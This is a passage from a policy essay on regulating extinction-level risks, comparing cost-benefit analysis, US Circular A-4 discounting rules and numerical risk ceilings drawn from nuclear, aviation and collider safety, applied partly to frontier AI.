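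Parson's more general criticism is that small changes to the inputs reverse the verdict on the collider. Posner got his figure of 1 in 10 million by interpolating between upper limits that two teams of scientists had calculated, so it was not a best estimate. With the limit of 1 in 500 million from the European laboratory CERN, the expected loss falls from $500 million to $10 million. With the lowest Brookhaven limit, it falls to $10,000. A conventional value of life would multiply Posner's $500 million by 40 to 100, to between $20 billion and $50 billion. The benefits are nearly as uncertain, and if they are $200 million a year, the collider is hardly worth building even if it is perfectly safe. Parson concludes that people will decide such cases by how they rank prudence against the pursuit of knowledge, and will choose their numbers to match.

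The calculation may still be useful, because it shows that the case against the collider depends almost entirely on the probability of catastrophe, which physicists can investigate. But it can't settle the matter while defensible estimates of that probability differ by a factor of thousands. Whether anyone can estimate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe is a separate dispute.

Posner's more useful idea is to run the calculation backwards, dividing annual spending on preventing a catastrophe by the loss it would cause. He treats the result as the probability that would justify the spending. For an asteroid strike that would kill 1.5 billion people, a budget of about $4 million a year implies a probability of about 1 in 800 million, but the estimated probability was roughly three thousand times higher. The gap is large enough to suggest underspending even if several inputs are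 wrong. Parson points out that the gap doesn't show how much more to spend, because that depends on what the next dollar would achieve. If no measure could reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on reducing it would be zero.

### The case for much more spending

Shulman and Thornley apply the method to larger probabilities and a different outcome, a global catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, whether or not humanity survives. They take most of their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, who gives a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next century, a 3 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics and a 10 percent chance of one from AI. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade. Shulman and Thornley calculate that the average American has about a 1 percent chance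 of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose a package of measures for the US government, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a system to detect new pathogens in wastewater, arms control and research on AI safety. Their itemised costs come to about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume the package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

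Since the world's population will stay below 9 billion, a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people would kill at least five-ninths of it. Cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves an expected 181,500 lives. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley suppose the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount the benefit at 7 percent a year. This reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the $400 billion cost.

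All of this benefit comes from American lives. About four-fifths of it, or some $517 billion, comes from people already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if future people aren't counted. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a risk reduction of half a percentage point, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

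The weakest input is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. They defend it by imagining every way the next decade might go, given what we know, and asking whether the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. No data directly support that judgment. They have stronger evidence for the pandemic measures, which account for most of the package's cost. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Judging by history, such pandemics have about a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and cutting that by a fifth seems achievable. The pandemic measures cost less than $32 billion a year, so they could pass a cost-benefit test without any forecast of an unprecedented event.

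Shulman and Thornley are partly addressing longtermists, people particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. Some longtermists argue that extinction would be overwhelmingly bad because it would prevent an enormous number of happy lives. Shulman and Thornley object that, as a guide to public policy, this argument would justify ruinous sacrifices now for minute reductions in risk, which no democratic government could sustain. They slightly overstate the contrast between this argument and one based on citizens' own safety, because a government can give weight to later generations and still limit what it demands of this one. But they are right that the argument based on citizens' own safety needs fewer controversial premises.

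They also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. The best measures against AI and pandemic disasters would be justified under either policy, and would leave less risk for further measures to remove. In their example, two safeguards each halve the chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen. If that chance starts at 1 percent, the first safeguard removes half a percentage point and the second a quarter of a point.

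Refuges, bunkers where a few people could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild, are harder to justify because they would save few people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would base funding for them on what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the future. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 each per year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year.

### Small countries and crowded budgets

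The main calculation depends on the United States being large and rich. The United Kingdom has about a fifth as many people, so even using the American value of a life, the conservative benefit of $646 billion would fall to about $135 billion, a third of the cost. The UK government also values a life at only about £2 million. With both adjustments, even the optimistic benefit of $8 trillion would fall to roughly $370 billion, a little less than the package costs. Most other countries are smaller or poorer than the United Kingdom.

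Shulman and Thornley propose that countries share the cost, since all of them gain when one reduces the risk. This makes economic sense, but it turns a national budget decision into an international negotiation in which each country would like the others to pay.

Even for the United States, a package can pass a cost-benefit test as a whole when some of its measures are not worth their cost, and officials should fund only those that are. The value of each measure also depends on which others the government has already funded, as the pathogen example shows. On Shulman and Thornley's conservative figures, the package's benefit is only about 1.6 times its cost, so some measures could fail the test even if the best and worst differ fairly modestly. Their preferred figures leave much more room for such differences.

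Martin and Pindyck (2014) show in *Averting Catastrophes* why judging threats one at a time can go wrong when society faces several. For example, averting any one of ten catastrophes might be worth a tenth of national income, but a country that paid that much to avert all ten would have nothing left to live on. As people give up more income, each further dollar matters more to them. This effect is small for a $20 billion safeguard in a rich country, but large for a programme that costs a substantial share of output.

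### Whose lives count, and when

In the hypothetical case, the safeguard reduces each person's annual risk of death by 9 in 10 million. At $10 million per life, that is worth $9 a year per person, so the safeguard must protect about 2.2 billion people who count to cover its $20 billion cost. If only the 340 million Americans count, it saves 306 expected lives, worth about $3 billion, which is far below the cost. Only the legal instruction about whom to count has changed.

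Regulators could also give foreigners partial weight, rather than counting them fully or ignoring them. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, suggests asking how much Americans would pay for environmental benefits to people abroad. Research suggests they would pay something, though less than for the same benefit to Americans. If the same approach applied to lives, the safeguard would pass the cost-benefit test once a foreign life counted for about a quarter of an American one.

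The safeguard might still fail the cost-benefit test even if the analysis counts everybody. The value of a statistical life reflects what people can afford to pay, so it is lower in poor countries. Parson's range of 40 to 100 times Posner's $50,000 implies a world average of $2 million to $5 million, which would put the value of the 7,200 expected lives at $14 billion to $36 billion. An official can avoid this problem by using $10 million for everyone, but that figure would reflect a decision to treat people equally rather than a measurement of what they would pay.

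Adding future people raises the total, by an amount that depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce the value of later costs and benefits. Analysts usually discount because money invested now would grow and because people prefer to have good things sooner. If a life is valued at $10 million, a death a hundred years from now would count today as a loss of $1.4 million at 2 percent, $520,000 at 3 percent and only about $12,000 at 7 percent. Investment growth is a good reason to discount money, but it is much less clear why a death should matter less because the victim was born later.

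About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year. If the safeguard's benefits included all future Americans, without discounting, it would take about 520 years of births to reach 2.2 billion people. At a 2 percent discount rate, all future births add the equivalent of only 180 million people, and the safeguard is worth less than $5 billion. The rate would have to fall to about 0.2 percent for future births to bring the total to 2.2 billion. If the value of a life rose by 1.9 percent a year as incomes grew, that would cancel nearly all of a 2 percent discount rate, and the safeguard would pass the cost-benefit test. However, nobody can responsibly forecast incomes five centuries ahead.

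With about 130 million births a year worldwide, a 2 percent discount rate adds the equivalent of 6.5 billion people to the 8 billion alive. Posner's doubling of the death toll was therefore close to what ordinary discounting would give. Without discounting, the total has no obvious limit. If a trillion people might yet live, the safeguard would be worth $9 trillion a year, close to a third of US output, for a risk reduction of less than 1 in 1 million. Results like this lead Shulman and Thornley to exclude distant generations from their main calculation.

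| People counted | Value of a life | Yearly benefit | Against a $20 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive | $10 million | $72 billion | Passes |
| Everyone alive | $2 million on average | $14 billion | Fails |
| Americans alive | $10 million | $3 billion | Fails |
| Americans alive and future Americans, discounted at 2 percent | $10 million | $5 billion | Fails |
| Americans alive, with foreigners at a quarter weight | $10 million | $20 billion | Just passes |
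| Everyone alive and all future people, discounted at 2 percent | $10 million | $131 billion | Passes |

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

These calculations assume that the expected loss is finite. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman described conditions under which it is infinite, a result he called a "dismal theorem".

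His argument begins with a quantity that scientists cannot estimate precisely, such as how much the Earth will eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubles. Because their data are limited, they are unsure of both its average value and how widely it might vary. Allowing for uncertainty about the variation produces a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which the probability of extreme values falls slowly, rather than extremely fast as it does in a thin-tailed distribution such as the bell curve.

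Weitzman considers how much an extra dollar would be worth to people in a ruined world. Economists often assume that its value is proportional to C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures how strongly people dislike losses when they are already poor. If η is 2, a dollar is worth 100 times as much when consumption falls to a tenth and 10,000 times as much when it falls to a hundredth. As consumption approaches zero, the dollar's value rises without limit.

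The expected value of saving a dollar for that future is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by the value of a dollar in it. In an invented example, each step into the tail cuts consumption to a tenth of its previous level and raises the value of a dollar 100-fold. Between step 10 and step 20, the value of a dollar rises by a factor of 10^20. If the probabilities follow a bell curve with steps of one standard deviation, they fall by a factor of about 10^65 over the same stretch, which more than cancels the rise. If the tail is fat and the probability falls with the fourth power of the distance, it falls only 16-fold. Each further outcome then adds more to the sum than the one before, so the sum grows without limit. Taken literally, this result means the present generation should give up almost everything to make that future slightly safer.

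Weitzman recognised that an infinite expected loss could not guide policy. He made it finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, linked to the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. The expected loss then depends on that minimum, and it grows without limit as society places a higher monetary value on its own survival. He concluded that the results of cost-benefit studies of climate change may depend mostly on how analysts treat the worst outcomes, which few had examined closely.

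William Nordhaus, the Yale economist whose climate model was a main target of this criticism, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He accepted the mathematics but argued that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption nears zero. The second condition implies that society would pay nearly all its income to avoid any chance of total ruin, however small, and people don't behave that way. Nordhaus also argued that governments could change course as bad news arrived, so a climate catastrophe would happen only if they kept doing too little.

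Robert Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that the infinite result disappears if the value of a dollar has an upper limit. A thin-tailed risk can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

Nordhaus and Pindyck have the stronger argument about infinity. The point about changing course is weaker for extinction, because a sudden catastrophe might give no warning. This section's calculations for extinction already limit the loss to $80 quadrillion, which is 8 billion deaths at $10 million each. Weitzman's deeper worry remains, because somebody has to choose the limit, and adding unlimited future generations removes the limit altogether.

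### Circular A-4

US agencies have limited freedom to choose these conventions. Since the early 1980s, presidents have ordered them to analyse the costs and benefits of major rules. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) provides guidance on how to do this in Circular A-4. Courts have struck down rules when agencies paid too little attention to the results of the analysis, although some statutes, such as the one governing toxic substances at work, require agencies to use another test.

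Under the 2003 version of the circular, agencies were to discount at both 3 and 7 percent, and could add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule had important effects on later generations. They were to focus the analysis on citizens and residents of the United States and report effects abroad separately.

In November 2023 OMB replaced it, saying the guidance should reflect new developments in economics and other sciences. The new version set a default discount rate of 2 percent, falling gradually to 1.1 percent for effects about 140 years away. It also gave agencies more room to count effects abroad and to give extra weight to costs and benefits for poor people. For an extinction risk, the change on foreign effects mattered far more than the lower discount rate, as the invented case shows.

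Economists disagreed about the revision. Cordes, who reviewed the draft for OMB, thought its proposed discount rate of 1.7 percent gave a false impression of precision and relied on years when monetary policy had kept interest rates unusually low. He preferred a default of 3 percent, with alternatives from 2 to 4 or 5 percent. He also wanted agencies to report effects on rich and poor separately and leave the weighting to politicians. Another reviewer finds in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* that most of the reviewers considered the changes on discounting, distribution and scope ill-advised.

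Some proposals would make cost-benefit analysis address catastrophe more directly. Eric Posner and the law professor Cass Sunstein have argued that agencies should count what people would pay to uphold their moral commitments, including those to future generations. Shulman and Thornley use this argument to justify public spending on refuges. They note that the Justice Department has already counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has proposed a separate Catastrophic Risk Review.

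The 2023 circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules only from 1 January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). Later that month, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and restore the 2003 version. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that some experts objected, citing the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, but Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, and Cordes both treat the revocation as complete.

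The 2003 version was still the working guidance in early 2026. The new discount rates that OMB (2026) published that March belong to a different circular and do not apply to regulatory analysis. Leiserson writes in *Reforming regulation* that the White House still requires formal cost-benefit analysis for most economically significant rules, but would exempt tax and benefit rules from it.

Under the restored guidance, the main analysis of the hypothetical safeguard would show about $3 billion in benefits and $20 billion in costs. Another $69 billion in benefits, from lives saved abroad, would be reported separately. An agency could still cite the second figure to argue for the safeguard, even though costs would exceed benefits in the main analysis.

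A regulator might also decide not to price the lives at all. In January 2026 the EPA announced, in a rule on emissions from gas turbines, that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing certain air pollutants while it considered other techniques. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that the EPA's reason was that the dollar figures had conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. A spokeswoman quoted in Mondaq's *There's No Such Thing As "Cost" Analysis Or "Benefit" Analysis* said that the agency was still considering the health effects. The EPA's reason would apply even more strongly to extinction, but a benefit without a price is easy to overlook when the costs are still in dollars.

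The 2003 circular recommends a break-even calculation for benefits that an agency cannot price. The agency calculates how large the unpriced benefit would have to be for the rule's benefits to equal its costs, which is similar to Posner's method of working backwards. In the invented case, the safeguard breaks even at about $2.8 million a life if the agency counts everyone alive, and at about $65 million if it counts only Americans.

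## Setting a maximum probability of catastrophe

The result of a cost-benefit test can depend on whom the agency counts. A legislature could reduce the agency's discretion by setting a maximum permitted probability of extinction. No firm could then run an activity that exceeded the limit, regardless of how profitable it was or how much it would cost to make safer. Lawmakers would still have to weigh risks against benefits, but they would do it once, in public, when they chose the limit.

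Choosing the limit early helps, because people who want to go ahead with something tend to find its risks acceptable. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) describes how this happened at the Brookhaven collider. The scientists who reviewed the collider's safety calculated several upper bounds on the chance that it would destroy the Earth, and first wrote that even a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they withdrew the remark and declined to say what bound would be acceptable. As Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly based on the original version of the review, and he knew of no attempt to seek authorisation again.

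Kent's other example is Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project. Compton reportedly said he would have called off the first tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above 3 in 1 million. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the figure up. In both cases a few scientists decided how much risk everyone on Earth should run, with no public standard to follow.

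Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe further practical advantages of a ceiling on risk. If the law measures different hazards in the same unit, firms and regulators can put their safety effort where it reduces risk the most. The law need not prescribe particular equipment, so it goes out of date less quickly and firms have a reason to invent cheaper safeguards. Like cost-benefit analysis, a ceiling treats rich and struggling industries alike.

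### The form of the rule

A risk threshold, as regulators call such a limit, has the general form

P(harm of at least size S within period T) ≤ p.

For human extinction, S is the death of everyone and T is usually a year. The law also has to specify whose activity the limit covers and which causes of harm count. For example, an AI developer might be responsible for an attack that somebody carries out using its system, but not for a war that breaks out years later because the system disrupted an economy.

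Lawmakers can limit either the total risk or the increase that one product causes. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the increase when a danger already exists, as with cyberattacks, because a developer should not be held responsible for attacks that would have happened anyway. They would state the increase in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

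The effect of a limit on the increase in extinction risk depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose ten firms release AI systems one after another, and each may add 1 in 100 million to the yearly chance of extinction. If every firm treats its rivals' earlier releases as part of the existing risk, all ten can comply while together adding 1 in 10 million. Koessler and colleagues also worry about including systems that competitors are about to release in the starting point, because each firm could then use the recklessness it expects from others to excuse its own.

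A limit on total risk prevents the risks of separately licensed activities from adding up to too much, but someone has to divide that limit among the activities. If lawmakers capped the risk from all human activities at 1 in 1 million a year, they could license a hundred activities at 1 in 100 million each. The next applicant would have to wait until an existing activity stopped or became safer. Without such a cap, a firm could also split one dangerous activity into ten licensed parts and claim a separate risk allowance for each.

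US rocket launch rules are a small-scale example of a risk limit in use. Regulators once set separate limits of 30 in 1 million for flying debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with one limit of 100 in 1 million for all three hazards combined. The total risk allowed barely changed, but a launch company could now offset more risk from debris with less risk from gas.

### Limits that regulators already use

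Nuclear regulators have used numerical limits for decades. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that US operators must keep the risk of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the risk of a large radioactive release below 1 in 1 million. This probably overstates how binding the US limits are, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses its safety goals mainly to judge whether plants in general need new requirements. If a hundred reactors operated exactly at the US core-damage limit, there would be about one core-damage accident per century. The French limit for reactor failure is stricter, at 1 in 100,000.

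The Commission derived its goals from risks that people already faced. Under its 1986 policy, a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident, and the same limit applied to their risk of dying from cancer. Accidents then killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the accident goal comes to about 5 in 10 million a year. The Commission had also compared nuclear power with coal, the main alternative.

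British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, a test that leans towards safety.

The best-known figure in aviation is 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour, which the US Federal Aviation Administration applies to failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. Certification guidance for large aircraft explains the figure using the accident record. Serious accidents had occurred about once every million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems had caused about a tenth of them, or about one every 10 million flight-hours. The guidance assumes that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures of this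 kind and divides the 1 in 10 million equally among them, which gives each a probability of 1 in 1 billion.

The aviation limit is less strict than it sounds because it covers only one failure in one hour of flight. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year and has a hundred possible failures, each exactly at the limit, has a 3 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous failure that year. That is three times the yearly chance of core damage that US regulators tolerate in a reactor, even though the aviation limit looks thousands of times stricter.

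Many regulators set separate limits for the risk to an individual and the risk of many deaths in one event. A common limit on individual risk is 1 in 1 million a year. This limit alone would not adequately protect against extinction. It would allow an activity with a 1 in 1 million yearly chance of killing everyone to operate without safeguards, because each person's risk would be exactly 1 in 1 million.

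For accidents with many victims, regulators use charts that plot the number of deaths against the highest tolerated frequency. On some charts the frequency falls in proportion to the deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people may happen only a tenth as often. The Dutch nuclear limit cuts the tolerated probability a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths. It allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in 1 billion for 1,000. Dutch officials chose this slope because they particularly wanted to avoid large disasters.

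If the Dutch line continued to 8 billion deaths, it would permit a yearly probability of about 2 × 10^−23. A line that started at the same point but fell only in proportion to the deaths would permit about 10^−14, which is hundreds of millions of times more. The permitted probability therefore depends almost entirely on a small choice about the slope, and neither line was meant for deaths on this scale.

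Regulators disagree even about accidents on a familiar scale. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in 1 million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Most regulators seem to have copied a number from another industry or country. Maritime regulators instead attempted a systematic calculation. They worked out how much economic benefit aviation produces for each death it causes and applied the same ratio to shipping. These limits show that numerical ceilings can work in law, but they give little guidance on how high to set one for the probability of extinction.

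### Kent's limit for a collider

Kent tried to derive a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe from existing policy. He began with the main limit that CERN scientists had calculated for the Brookhaven collider, a chance of catastrophe below 2 in 100 million over ten years of operation. They called this limit "safe and stringent" and said the collider could safely run for 500 million years. Kent points out that the collider could meet this limit and still probably destroy the Earth in that time.

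The figure was an upper limit, and the true risk may well have been zero. The physicists had reasoned that natural collisions of the same kind happen throughout space, so frequent catastrophes would have left visible traces. That evidence rules out a large risk but doesn't show how small the risk is. Kent argues that anyone who relies on a limit alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the true risk were equal to the limit.

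With 6 billion people alive at the time, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths. Kent thinks no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public. He concludes that the limit alone was not reassuring, but leaves open whether the theoretical arguments for the collider's safety were enough.

Kent then compares the collider with British policy on radioactive waste, which required operators to keep reducing the yearly risk of serious harm to the people most exposed until it fell below 1 in 1 million. A typical accident of this kind would kill about five people. An event that kills 6 billion people is roughly a billion times as deadly, so he divides the permitted probability by a billion and gets 10^−15 a year. If the Earth could support about 10 billion people for another billion years, with each living for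 a century, extinction would prevent about 10^17 future lives. Counting those lives lowers the limit by another factor of 10 million, to 10^−22 a year.

The step from 1 in 1 million to 10^−15 is open to challenge. The waste policy limited the risk to each person in a small exposed group, and its reason for permitting that level was not that only about five people would die. A collider with a 1 in 1 million yearly chance of destroying the Earth would expose each person to no more risk than the policy allowed. Kent gets his much lower figure only by adding the premise that the permitted probability should shrink at least as fast as the death toll grows. That premise is reasonable, and the Dutch chart goes further, but British waste policy does not establish it.

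Kent considers several objections, including that his limits ignore the experiment's possible benefits. A discovery in physics could save many lives, and the chance of that need not be small compared with 10^−15. He accepts this in part, but replies that a benefit can only justify a risk, not make it negligible, and the physicists had claimed that the risk was negligible. Another objection is that such strict limits would stop much of human activity. Kent answers that nobody has shown this, and that further theoretical work and cautious early experiments could have considerably lowered the upper bounds on the Brookhaven risk. It is a separate question whether any evidence could support a figure as low as 10^−15.

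### Russell's limit for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, proposed a much looser limit in December 2025, in pretrial testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that the risk people would accept as reasonable is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He said the risk from AI should be comparable to or lower than the background risk from asteroids.

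Whitworth reports a different way to derive the maximum in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. Russell told him that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 1 billion.

Russell's starting figure is a thousand times stricter than the US limit for core damage and a hundred times stricter than the French one. Had he started from the US figure and tightened it by the same ten to a hundred times, the result would have been between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 million. Starting from the US limit on large radioactive releases, which is closer to what the public fears, would give between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million. The invented activity, with its safeguard, would just meet the looser end of that range.

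Russell's step from a meltdown to extinction errs in the other direction, by tightening the limit too little. Extinction would kill 800,000 times as many people as a reactor accident that killed 10,000, yet he tightens the limit by a factor of 100 at most. Scaling his starting figure in proportion to deaths would give a limit of about 1 in 8 trillion. His proposal is therefore better understood as a minimum demand than as a consequence of nuclear policy.

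The comparison with asteroids supports his figure more directly. Kent puts the chance that an asteroid 10 kilometres wide will hit the Earth at 1 in 100 million a year. He puts the annual chance of extinction from such a strike between 1 in 1 billion and 1 in 100 million, the same range as Russell's. An activity within this range would at most roughly double a danger that humanity has always lived with.

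Kent nevertheless rejects this "asteroid test". Everyone now alive will probably die of natural causes within 120 years, but that would not excuse an industry that killed an extra 10,000 people a year without their agreement. The risk from asteroids may also be partly avoidable, since people can track them and may be able to deflect them. Kent's argument is the stronger one, because natural risks are useful for judging the scale of other risks but do not justify adding to them.

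Most of these doubts don't undermine Russell's case against the AI companies, because estimates of the danger from AI are far above any of the proposed limits. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher. Russell told Whitworth that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. That multiple is consistent with a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, or roughly 10 percent over a century. If the 10 percent applied to a single decade, the multiple would be about ten times greater. Even if the researchers were overestimating the risk a thousandfold, the actual risk would still be at least a hundred times Russell's limit.

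Russell also has a moral argument that does not depend on the exact figure. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes him as calling it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies gamble with everyone's lives. In his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* to a US Senate forum, Russell (2023) asked that developers prove to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, as makers of aircraft and medicines must, but he gave no maximum probability. A limit works best when developers also bear the burden of proof, because otherwise a firm can carry on until somebody else shows that it has exceeded the limit.

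### Whether expected deaths are the right scale

With 8 billion people alive, Russell's 1 in 100 million comes to 80 expected deaths a year. Kent defends this kind of multiplication with two principles. First, people generally consider a gamble at least as bad as suffering its average loss for certain, which is why they buy insurance. Second, a disaster that kills many people is at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths. So a 1 in 100 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing 80 people for certain.

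Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Leaving the population out would be stranger, because a small chance of killing everyone would then count for no more than the same chance of killing one person. But expected deaths don't distinguish an activity that is certain to kill some people from one that will most likely never hurt anybody, a difference central to Keating's account.

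The scale also makes Russell's limit look oddly strict. Road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, and no government proposes to ban it. Kent's test case was a physics experiment with no immediate practical use. Few people would accept even ten certain deaths for such an experiment, but they accept far more for things they value highly. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that agencies sometimes accept considerably higher risks when the benefits outweigh them.

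A ceiling as low as 1 in 100 million therefore needs a reason beyond the number of deaths. The most likely one is Parfit's point that extinction also ends the human future, which a count of expected deaths leaves out. Calculating expected deaths is useful for translating a tiny probability into something familiar and for identifying limits that are plainly too loose, but regulators can't use it to decide how much lower the limit should be.

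### Using risk limits to set capability limits

Koessler and colleagues agree that a risk threshold is in principle the ideal test of whether a company should train or release an AI system, but they do not think anyone can yet estimate the risks well enough to rely on one. They would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards or a halt. It is much easier for a company to test whether a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen than to estimate how many people will die as a result.

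The method begins with a limit on risk. Analysts then trace the ways an ability could lead to harm, estimate the likelihood of each step, and look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a regulator lets an AI model add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic, and ten groups a year try to cause one. A model that raised each group's chance of success by 1 in 1 million would just reach the limit, so the regulator would set the capability threshold at that level of help. A more capable model that raised each group's chance by 1 in 10,000 would add 100 times the permitted risk. The company could release it only with safeguards that stopped at least 99 percent of the added risk.

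The calculation moves the uncertainty to an earlier stage without removing it. If it assumed that ten groups were trying when there were really a hundred, the capability threshold would be ten times too lenient, and the company's tests would not reveal the mistake. But analysts can make the estimate before a launch is imminent, and outsiders can check it. Koessler and colleagues also suggest having different assessors estimate different steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no assessor can easily steer the total towards the answer a company wants.

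Koessler and colleagues insist that risk estimates should inform these decisions, not determine them. A company that exceeded a risk threshold might have to run further tests or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the launch. It could also keep a capability threshold that was too lenient according to its own risk estimates, if it had good reason to distrust them or if the capability brought large benefits. This flexibility is sensible when the estimates are poor, but it gives up much of what made a ceiling attractive, because companies will tend to find reasons to exceed a limit they are allowed to overrule. Koessler and colleagues partly address this concern by saying that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limits.

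Some specialists doubt that the comparison with older industries is valid. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a discussion at the AI Action Summit among AI companies, officials and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. Some participants pointed out that advanced AI is new and constantly changing, that there are few past incidents to learn from, and that a general-purpose system can cause harm in too many ways to list. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

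The reply is right that regulators did not wait for a long record of meltdowns. But nuclear engineers could measure how often pumps and valves failed and combine those rates into an estimate for the whole plant, and nobody has comparable figures for the parts of an AI system. The US nuclear safety goals also leave out sabotage, because the Commission saw no basis for measuring that risk. Deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers of AI, so a limit that left it out would miss much of the risk.

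The participants also warned that precise numbers can conceal value judgements. This applies to all the limits above, especially Kent's, where the decision to count future people changes the limit by a factor of 10 million.

### The ceiling applied to the invented case

If the maximum probability of catastrophe is set at 1 in 100 million, the hypothetical activity must stop. Its risk is 100 times the maximum without its safeguard and still ten times the maximum with it, and no other safeguard is available.

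| Ceiling on the yearly probability of extinction | Expected deaths a year at the ceiling | How far the activity exceeds it, with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million (the looser end of Russell's range) | 80 | 10 times |
| 1 in 1 billion (the stricter end) | 8 | 100 times |
| 1 in 8 billion | 1 | 800 times |
| 10^−15 (Kent, counting people now alive) | 0.000008 | 100 million times |

All these ceilings would rule out the activity, even with the safeguard. The feasibility standard would have let an indispensable activity continue with the safeguard, as would a cost-benefit test that counted everyone alive. A ban gives up the remaining $80 billion of yearly profit to prevent 800 expected deaths, or $100 million per death prevented. That is ten times the value of a life used earlier, so the ban makes sense if extinction is at least ten times as bad as the same number of separate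 deaths. Many people who care about the human future would readily accept that.

Setting two limits, as in the British model, would give a different result. If the law prohibited any risk above 1 in 1 million and accepted any risk below 1 in 100 million, the activity's risk would fall between the two. The firm would have to install the safeguard, which easily passes the cost test if the test counts everyone alive. The firm could then probably continue the activity, because a ban would cost ten times what removing the remaining risk is worth.

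A simple ceiling can also increase overall risk if it blocks an activity that protects people. Suppose the invented activity produced vaccines that cut the yearly chance of extinction from pandemics by 5 in 10 million. With the safeguard in place, the activity would add only 1 in 10 million, so stopping it would leave humanity in more danger. Lawmakers could avoid this by limiting the net increase in risk. But officials would then have to estimate the catastrophes an activity prevents as well as those it might cause, and firms would have an incentive to exaggerate the protection they provide.

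## Regulating by harm, capability and computing power

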